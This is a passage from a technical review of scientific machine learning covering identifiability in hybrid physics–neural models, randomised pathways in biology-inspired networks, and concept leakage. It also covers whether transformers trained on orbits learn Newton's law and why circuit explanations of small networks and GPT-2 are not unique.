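In an additive model, it is clear what a small network contribution means. But in many hybrids the network transforms the equation's output or feeds into the equation, and someone has to design a new penalty for each arrangement. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) proposes a method that works for any arrangement. It assumes that a network can make up for a wrong physical parameter only if its weights are so finely tuned that small changes to them would make the fit much worse. If so, training should favour weights that can change a little without worsening the fit much.

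At each step, sharpness-aware training temporarily moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, computes an update there, and applies it to the original weights. Takeishi leaves the physical parameters, θ, out of the temporary move, because a fit that stays good while θ changes is a sign that the data don't determine θ. For a simulated pendulum, moving θ as well made the error in θ about ten times as large.

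The table gives typical errors in the physical parameters for four of Takeishi's six tasks.

| Task | Trained for fit alone | Penalty on the network's contribution | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, from its angles | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Two reacting, diffusing chemicals | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Pendulum, from images | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

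The penalty gave the most accurate parameters on the first two tasks, which are additive, and the new method did so on the other two. Prediction error did not reliably show how accurate the parameters were. In the wind tunnel, the sharpness-aware model predicted only about 4% better than the one trained for fit alone, though its parameter was more than 30 times closer to the reference value. For the pendulum's angles, the penalty gave the most accurate parameter but by far the worst predictions.

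In a fifth task, the penalty failed on an additive model. An oscillator's restoring force had a linear part and a cubic part, but the equation included only the linear part. The error in the linear coefficient was 0.187 with the penalty and 0.013 with sharpness-aware training. Takeishi doesn't explain the difference, but the cubic part rises with displacement much as the linear part does, so the penalty probably caused the same error as it did with the weight on the arm. In the pendulum task, the missing term was damping, which depends on velocity. Velocity peaks when displacement is near zero, so damping resembles the known force much less.

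The method assumes that with the correct physical parameter, the network has only a simple function left to learn. Takeishi acknowledges that without specific assumptions about how the data arose, neither this method nor earlier ones will necessarily find the correct value. For the arm, it isn't obvious that sin x is simpler for a network to learn than sin x − 0.77x. Takeishi adds that often no correct value exists. The arm has one, because someone can take the weight off, but a single transmission rate for an epidemic may not, because it stands in for millions of different encounters.

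### Smaller networks

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto restrict the network more directly. They consider only networks small enough that the data include at least four observations for every trainable number. They write each network as an explicit formula inside the equations, which lets them calculate confidence intervals for its weights as well as for the physical parameters. They then rank the candidates by prediction error, a score that penalises extra parameters, and the width of the confidence intervals. They sometimes also remove weights that are both small and poorly determined.

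In the simulated epidemic, the compact hybrid recovered the transmission rate to within 0.16%, while the conventional one missed it by 20%. The gain was smaller in a simulation of two interacting species with 60 noisy observations. The compact model, with 14 trainable parameters, recovered the strengths of the two interactions with errors of 3.8% and 2.0%, compared with 5.5% and 2.3% for a conventional hybrid with 630 parameters. Network size doesn't fully explain these gains, because the conventional search for the epidemic had also tried a network of the same compact design, and the two approaches trained their networks differently.

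All four test systems were simulations, and the handwritten equations were correct. Confidence intervals are calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form. Suppose the engineer with the arm replaces the flexible network with a single term, bx³. The best fit is θ ≈ 3.99 and b ≈ −0.15. The predicted torque is never off by more than 0.01, and even moderately noisy data would give a narrow interval for θ, but around 4 rather than the true value of 3. Using a compact term removes the ambiguity in θ, but the estimate is correct only if that term has the right shape.

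### Recordings from several systems

In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) study hybrid models that have to describe many systems at once. In their main example, each recording comes from a pendulum with its own natural frequency, damping and driving force. The equation describes an ideal pendulum, so the model has a named parameter for the frequency. A network has to account for the damping and driving force, using a few unnamed latent variables as input. These variables are ambiguous because the model can stretch or warp them and have the network undo the change.

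Their remedy is to give the model a few other recordings of the same pendulum, which it uses to estimate the likely values of the unnamed variables before it processes the new recording. This is a form of meta-learning, since the model learns across many small groups of examples. They prove that, under certain conditions, the data then determine the unnamed variables up to a linear transformation. The conditions include that different values of the latent variables always produce different recordings, and that the training data cover enough different systems. For three unknown quantities, each with two statistics to learn, the minimum is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In their experiment, recovery was good with seven pendulums and levelled off from eight onwards.

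| Forced, damped pendulum | Earlier hybrid | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding the recording | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Error in predicting the same pendulum from a new start | 1.74 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of the unnamed variables with the true ones | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Squared error in the named frequency | 0.041 | 0.016 |

The two models reconstructed the recordings about equally well, and only predictions from a new starting position revealed that the earlier model had described the pendulum incorrectly. Ye and colleagues suggest using such predictions as a substitute test when the true parameters are unknown, as with their videos of a real double pendulum.

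The method helps named parameters less. On a simulated double pendulum, the squared error in the physical parameters fell only from 0.397 to 0.385. The theorem applies to the network's variables, and even those may be mixtures that need further work to name. Adding more systems would not be enough to recover the engineer's parameter. If ten arms had identical springs and different weights w, θ = 1 would still fit all ten if the network learned 2x + w sin x. The method also requires someone to know which recordings belong together. For the real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues grouped each clip with the seven just before it, and they accept that the method can't be used when there is no basis for grouping.

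### Randomised pathways

In networks wired from biological databases, each node gets its name from its connections, and no equation specifies what it should compute. If the names matter to what the network learns, scrambling the connections should hurt the network's performance.

*Sparsity is All You Need* reports this test on 15 published models. The researchers replaced each model's biological connections with the same number of random ones, then ran both versions 20 times on different splits of the data. Performance did not differ significantly for 12 models. For the other three, the randomised version did significantly better, though only by 0.005 to 0.013 on scores with a maximum of 1. P-NET, the prostate cancer model, had an AUC of 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with three kinds of randomisation. Thirty further randomisations of five of the models gave similar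 results, so the first set hadn't been unusually lucky.

The randomised networks also ranked relevant genes highly. In a model that predicts whether cancer will return, 21 of the 100 most important features were already linked to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were random. The researchers conclude that the pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability. That goes a little too far, because they checked input features, which keep their correct names in both versions. A gene that predicts cancer should rank highly in almost any network that predicts well. But after randomisation, a hidden node called "DNA repair" receives an arbitrary set of genes, so its name is false even though the network predicts just as well.

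Fortelny and Bock had run a similar control in 2020 with a different result. When they shuffled the connections in their T-cell network, it generally predicted less well. Before they corrected for uneven connectivity, the shuffled networks highlighted known regulators of the T-cell receptor about as often as the real one. After the correction, the real network was among the best. This is some evidence that correct connections can help. However, it comes from a single well-studied pathway, while the later comparison covered 15 models.

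### Importance scores

Biologists use these networks mainly for the importance scores of their hidden nodes. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. All the copies predicted about as well as the original. Many scores hardly changed, but in two of the six layers the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second across the copies. The scores of another model, DTox, were much less stable. The correlation between two copies' scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so one copy's ranking could be nearly the reverse of another's.

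Next they tested whether a node's importance score depended on its position in the network. When they trained P-NET on equally informative inputs, as Fortelny and Bock had done with their own network, some nodes still got consistently higher scores than others. They also shuffled the patients' outcomes to remove any real relationship with the inputs. Prediction fell to chance, but the importance scores stayed on a similar scale and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the unshuffled data. Nodes that received input from more of the network had higher scores. P-NET already adjusted for a node's direct connections, but this did not fully remove the effect.

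To keep named nodes interpretable, Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose averaging importance scores over many copies of the network and subtracting the scores obtained with shuffled outcomes. The androgen receptor, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, remained important after this correction, as did MDM4, which laboratory experiments in the original P-NET study also supported. TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, scored lower with the real outcomes than with shuffled ones. When they trained the network on four kinds of cancer, the scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards. They interpret this as evidence that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease. Subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations, so the laboratory evidence for MDM4 is more convincing.

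Randomly deleting nodes during training, as Fortelny and Bock did, also helps. In their T-cell network, deleting 10% of nodes raised the median correlation between copies from 0.737 to 0.912, with almost no loss of accuracy. But few developers run such checks. Of 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one other had been compared with networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

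### Concept leakage

The units in a concept bottleneck are trained on labelled examples of the concepts they are named after, but they can still carry other information because each usually gives a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose the unit for bone spurs gives 0.90 for most knees with spurs and 0.95 for knees that have both spurs and thinning bone, which isn't on the list of concepts. Both scores count as a correct "yes", but the second stage can learn to treat the small difference as a sign of thinning bone. Researchers call this *leakage*.

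Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They had concept units for "four" and "five", and used the scores to tell odd from even among other handwritten digits. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the correct answers could not separate odd from even. A classifier that used the scores still did better than chance.

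Leakage also makes a doctor's corrections unreliable. If the doctor confirms the spurs by changing 0.95 to 1, the hidden information about thinning bone disappears, and the grade may change for a reason unrelated to spurs.

Defenders can reply that this is a training fault that designers can fix by rounding each score to 0 or 1, or by training the second stage on the doctors' labels instead of the scores. Both steps make the names more reliable but usually make the model less accurate, because it loses information it had been using. Rounded scores can also still carry extra information. If the "four" unit often scores nines as fours, its errors still carry information about nines. A more direct check is to take only the knees that have spurs and see whether the score still predicts something else about the patient.

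### Mechanistic models without a network

Some of these problems also occur outside neural networks. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models built entirely from named biological quantities, such as reaction rates. In every model, the predictions were very sensitive to some combinations of parameters and almost insensitive to others. The researchers called such models "sloppy". Even fitting them to large amounts of ideal data would often leave many individual parameters poorly determined.

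A reaction rate in a sloppy model keeps its meaning, but the data barely constrain its value. Gutenkunst and colleagues also found that a model can predict well while its individual parameters remain very uncertain, because the predictions depend mostly on the combinations of parameters that the data do determine. They advised modellers to concentrate on predictions. That is a reasonable defence of mechanistic models for prediction, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people can interpret the parameters one by one.

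Better experiments can restore some of a named parameter's meaning, as data from a second outbreak did for Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto's epidemic model. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that direct measurements of individual parameters would have to be extremely precise and nearly complete to improve many of the predictions. But someone who needs a particular rate, perhaps because a drug acts on it, still has to find an experiment whose results depend on that rate.

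## Does training for prediction yield the mechanism?

A modeller who writes an equation into a network decides beforehand which mechanism the network will contain. Many people hope this is unnecessary, because a network that predicts a system well enough might discover the mechanism by itself. Planetary motion is a convenient test, since astronomers have two excellent descriptions of it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predict where a planet will be but don't explain what makes it move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipse as the result of the Sun's pull, which weakens with the square of the distance.

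Kepler's description of a planet's orbit as an ellipse is an empirical explanation, and Newton's law of gravitation is a mechanistic one. If another body comes close, the planet leaves its ellipse but still obeys Newton's law. On an undisturbed orbit, both give the right positions, so we can't tell from accurate predictions which one a network has learned.

### A network trained on orbits

Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network with Newton's second and third laws of motion built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network without those laws built in. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, so the network could predict a planet's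 next position as a language model predicts the next word. The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

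To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*, which, unlike an ordinary probe, tests how the network itself learns something new. Inductive bias is a learning procedure's tendency to favor some functions over others when many fit the data. A physicist who measures a new quantity on a few orbits will expect it to depend on the *state* of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should also extrapolate based on the state.

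Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 orbits and a number for each orbit, calculated from its state by a linear formula. The formula differed between datasets. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, continuing its training on the new task, and then ran all the copies on the same new orbits. Any one copy should give nearly the same number to two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different numbers to orbits in very different states. For comparison, the researchers used an *oracle*, a simple model that received the state directly. The network did badly compared with the oracle. Its copies often gave similar numbers to orbits in very different states, and different numbers to orbits in nearly the same state.

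### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force, supplying the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length one, which meant that predicting them didn't require the masses. The network's predictions for the other points were still poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas.

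| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Here r is the distance between the planet and its sun, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The search was capable of finding Newton's law, because it did so in all five samples when run on the oracle's predictions. The oracle predicted each force from the two most similar states in its training data.

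The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network contains five other laws. Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

The comparison with the oracle was also somewhat unfair, because the oracle was given the planet's mass and the network was not. The force depends on that mass, but a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about it, as Lemos and colleagues found with Mercury and Venus. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. A network that applied the 1/r² rule could have calculated the forces along the rest of the orbit from either one. They also trained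 another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly, so their masses can be recovered from the orbits. The search then returned a simpler but still incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

The researchers ran a small version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. The predictions were mostly poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and the models were not fine-tuned.

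### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues also tried two settings in which the state is easier to define than a planet's, which is a set of continuous numbers. In the first, which they call a lattice, a walker on a line of up to five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. The network takes the list of moves as input and predicts the next one. In the second, the input is the moves of a game of Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. The state is the walker's position in the first setting and the arrangement of the board in the second.

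The trained networks predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time in both settings. The researchers then fine-tuned copies on small datasets that assigned a random 0 or 1 to each state. One score measures how consistently the copies gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that end in the same state. Another measures how well they separated sequences that end in different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

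| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no prior training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a running summary from one move to the next, which suits it to tracking a position. The LSTM did well on the lattice. Learning to predict moves did not improve either of the transformer's scores on Othello.

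The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The trained transformer's score for separating boards was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

The lattice suggests why a network trained for prediction might not track the walker's position at every step. With five positions, all three moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network can predict the legal moves correctly without distinguishing these positions. The difference affects which moves are legal only later, when the walker reaches an end. A transformer has access to all the earlier moves at every step, so it could compute the position only when the prediction depends on it.

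Learning to predict moves still helped in a separate test, where Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to identify which colour had more pieces on the board. The transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It must have learned a good deal that helps with questions about the board, even though its copies didn't extrapolate as if the board were the state.

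### From bins to coordinates

The orbit network might have failed because of how it received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Kepler to Newton* that each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of values. Before training, the values for neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its learned values with an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A force that depends on distance is hard to calculate from such inaccurate positions, although the network's later layers might correct some of the error.

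They measured the effect of the bins in small experiments on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet soon falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every size of training set they tried.

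A precise encoding of the force still didn't appear until the researchers changed the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They trained networks on simulated orbits around a fixed Sun and used linear probes to look in the activations for the force and its components, and for quantities that describe the ellipse, including its axis lengths and orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
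|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian.

### Why two positions favour the force

A planet's most recent displacement is a good guide to its next one, and its acceleration supplies the correction. If a is the acceleration and Δt is a short time step, then approximately

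r(next) = 2r(now) − r(previous) + Δt²a

where each r is now a position, with an x and a y coordinate. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2 and units in which GM = 1, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, which moves through an angle of 0.2 radians in each step. If it is now at (1, 0), it was previously at (0.98007, −0.19867). The Sun's pull gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0), so the formula predicts

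x(next) = 2 × 1 − 0.98007 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.97993

The true value is 0.98007. Without the force term, the prediction would be 1.01993, which is outside the orbit and has about 300 times the error of the prediction with it. A network given two positions can do most of this calculation by adding and subtracting, so the force is the main thing the network has to learn in training.

The restricted network could still have calculated the ellipse from two positions and then moved the planet along it. Two positions give an estimate of the planet's distance r and speed v, and when GM = 1, half the length of the ellipse's long axis is 1/(2/r − v²). But this would be a roundabout way to predict one short step.

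The restriction also depends on a fact about the data that a physicist might not know in other cases. The Sun has the same mass in every simulated orbit, so the planet's acceleration depends only on its position. If the mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the model would need a third position to measure how quickly the planet's velocity was changing and so how strongly the Sun was pulling. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the general point that every successful learner needs some inductive bias, so researchers can choose only which one to use. A model with weaker assumptions is less exposed to false ones, but it needs more data and may learn spurious correlations.

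### The ellipse gives better forecasts

Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network had lower prediction errors than the network with two positions, including many steps ahead. Of the results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hope of finding mechanisms through prediction.

They attribute this to noise. If the current position is wrong by 0.001, the formula above makes the next position wrong by 0.002 and the one after that by 0.003. After 50 steps the error is about 0.05, even if we ignore its effect on the force. A network with 100 positions can average such errors out, because three numbers are enough to fix an ellipse in a plane when the Sun's position is known. The orbits also made this easy, because each recording covered at least one full orbit and nothing ever disturbed the planet.

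So training for accurate prediction did not favor the force law here. Liu and colleagues got a precise encoding of the force by withholding information that would have improved the forecasts. They knew to withhold it because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity. They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world. *From Observation to Insight* leaves open whether larger predictive models will learn mechanisms unaided, and recommends designing models to search for them.

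The usual argument for wanting the mechanism anyway is that it should still work in unfamiliar conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that this is true of their Newtonian network, but they did not test it. There is some reason to doubt it, because all the training orbits had the same Sun in the same place, so the network could have learned the pull at each point in space without learning how the pull depends on mass. If someone doubled the Sun's mass, the network would probably go on predicting the old orbits.

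Nor do the probes show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (r(next) − 2r(now) + r(previous))/Δt²

If a layer contains the two past positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can recover the components of the force by subtraction, whether or not the network calculated them. Subtraction can't explain the whole result, because the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. But only an intervention on the supposed representation of the force could show that the network relies on it.

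### Did fine-tuning damage the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Vafa and colleagues in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning changes the representation it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data.

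| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues also looked at the neurons that fine-tuning had altered most. The best correlation between any of these neurons and the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not change. They call this erasure, which seems too strong for a fall of that size. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. That is a fair criticism of the test on our solar system, whose planets share one Sun. It applies less to the larger test of the strength of the force, for which Vafa and colleagues sampled suns of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

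Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict simulations of a supernova, and all of them predicted badly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy failed too, with an average error of about 140%. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%. The network had evidently learned about the energy during fine-tuning, so the test couldn't show what it had learned before.

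Their positive result is weaker than it sounds. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for about 83% of the variation in the force. When they applied symbolic regression to its output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the sun's mass. Newton's law has no such term, and it multiplies 1/r² by the masses. They count the 1/r² part as recovering the law, but a physicist who didn't already know the law would have no obvious reason to discard the other term. In one of their tests on fluids, symbolic regression gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct 1.5. But the pressure was one of the network's inputs, so this is weak evidence that the network had discovered anything.

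The two groups may both be right, because they measured different things. The unchanged network's activations can contain a fair amount of information about the force even if the network fails to build on it when learning about forces from a few examples. The first finding matters more for extracting a law from a finished network, and the second matters more for fine-tuning the network on new physics problems.

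### Later tests

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers on pairs of orbiting bodies. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the plain network predicted the direction of the force poorly. The average cosine between the predicted and true directions was 0.337, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean a right angle. This result comes from a single trained network. The researchers also updated all of its weights, so Internò and colleagues' objection applies here too.

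Christou and colleagues also trained networks to predict each planet's angular momentum alongside its next position. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, and it stays constant along an undisturbed orbit. The extra task reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 1.0755 to 0.1437 (in squared units of the distance from the Earth to the Sun), although the networks didn't use the angular momentum output when forecasting. Some of the benefit may have come from extra information, since the researchers calculated the angular momentum from true masses and velocities. When they gave all the networks those masses and velocities as inputs, the gap narrowed, with an error of 0.2301 without the extra task and 0.1377 with it. The extra task then helped in only three of five pairs of training runs.

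Networks that forecast more accurately did not always follow physical laws more closely. In one comparison, a network that took account of the relative positions and motions of the bodies cut forecast error from 0.2034 to 0.0630, but the drift in angular momentum along its predicted orbits rose from 0.4537 to 0.6078. Forecast error would therefore have been a misleading way to judge which network had learned the conservation law.

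Training for prediction sometimes produces a method that people recognise. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied transformers trained on the motion of a damped spring. They used correlational and causal tests to look for the intermediate quantities that several known methods would need, and concluded that the networks use the matrix exponential method. For a given spring and time step, this method calculates the next position and velocity as fixed weighted sums of the current ones. It follows from the equation of motion but doesn't calculate the spring's force as a separate step, so a network can solve the equation without representing the force, which a physicist would look for first.

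*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) also goes beyond probes. Its networks predict sequences from simple rules such as x(next) = px(1 − x), where p controls the behaviour. The researchers copied the output of one attention layer between two runs with the same history but different values of p, a method called activation patching. For a related rule based on sines, patching the second layer removed about 100%, 97% and 59% of the difference between the two predictions in three networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks use p, but the route by which it affects the prediction varies between training runs.

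In other sciences, researchers have mostly tested whether predictions hold up in unusual conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* compares learned weather models with HRES, a leading forecasting system based on physical equations. The learned models did worse on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. They tended to predict too few records and to underestimate how extreme the records were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. We would expect this from models that had learned the usual patterns of the weather without all the physics behind them, but the comparison doesn't show what is inside them.

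Biologists can change a protein's sequence to test networks that predict its shape. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* finds that the predicted shapes stay the same in cases where, according to physics, they should change. *AlphaInterp* explains that if AlphaFold mainly matches patterns from its training examples, the drug and protein design tools built on it may be unreliable for proteins unlike those examples.

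## Does a trained network have one correct description?

Two networks trained on the same data can work differently, as the networks trained on chaotic sequences did. Many researchers still expect each trained network to have one mechanism and one set of features, which better tools would eventually find. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and cite a survey that describes the field's goal as finding a network's "ground truth" features.

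### Two formulas in one network

Suppose a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, and there are at least two ways to compute it:

- either but not both: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- one without the other: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses. Looking inside may not settle the matter either. Take a network with four neurons:

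h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network outputs yes when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is greater than zero. Neuron h₁ is active only for "a and not b", and h₂ only for "b and not a". If a researcher deletes h₃ and h₄, the network still gives the right answer every time, which suggests the description "one without the other". But h₃ is active for "a or b", and h₄ only for "a and b". The network also gives the right answer every time with only these two neurons, which suggests the description "either but not both".

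A common test of a circuit is whether it reproduces the network's answers by itself, and both pairs pass. Four larger sets also pass, including h₁, h₂ and h₄, which has one more neuron than it needs. Another test is whether the network fails when the circuit is removed. Neither pair passes this test, because the remaining pair can still produce the answers. A full description would say that the network uses both pairs at once, so a researcher who reports only one is only partly right.

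The choice of neurons is not the only source of ambiguity. Here is a different network, with two neurons, that answers yes when p − q is greater than zero:

p = 3a + 2b

q = ReLU(4a + 5b − 4)

| a | b | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

To describe this network in logical terms, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "true". If p is true above 1 and q above 3, then p means "a or b" and q means "a and b", and the network computes "either but not both". If p is true above 2.5 and q above 0.5, then p means a and q means b, and the last step computes "one without the other". Both readings fit every row of the table.

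An interchange intervention can distinguish these readings of p. On the input (0, 1), p is 2. If we copy this value into the run on (0, 0), where q is 0, then p − q becomes 2 and the network outputs yes, as we would expect if p means "a or b". If p meant a, the output would have stayed no, because a is 0 in both runs. The intervention rules out one reading here, but interventions on trained networks often give less clear results.

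### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

A search for circuits tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that made no errors. Each circuit had an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543.

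They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas and searching for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, and 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

The figure of 45,543 probably overstates the disagreement. Some of the circuits may differ only by a spare component, as the circuit with h₁ and h₂ differs from the one with h₁, h₂ and h₄. The search also didn't use interventions, so it would have accepted both readings of p and q. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because interventions, the field's strictest common test, did not single out one formula.

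Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks have many explanations partly because they have spare capacity.

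Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that language models are very different from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

### Seven choices an analyst has to make

Researchers can check whether reasonable analysts would reach the same conclusion about a language model, even though nobody can list every circuit in it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on a task in which the model has to name the right person. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", it should continue with "Anna". Mahale was concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second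 competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective used to search for the circuit
- the method of deleting a connection
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations
- the measure of how well the circuit works
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

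Every option came from published work. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations but ran only 15,840 because one of the search objectives crashed. Of the combinations run, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components took part. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement, from 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

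Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers named in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still differed. For random sets of connections of matching sizes, 38.2% of pairs differed. The circuits therefore carry information about where the behaviour happens, but not enough for two analysts to rely on agreeing.

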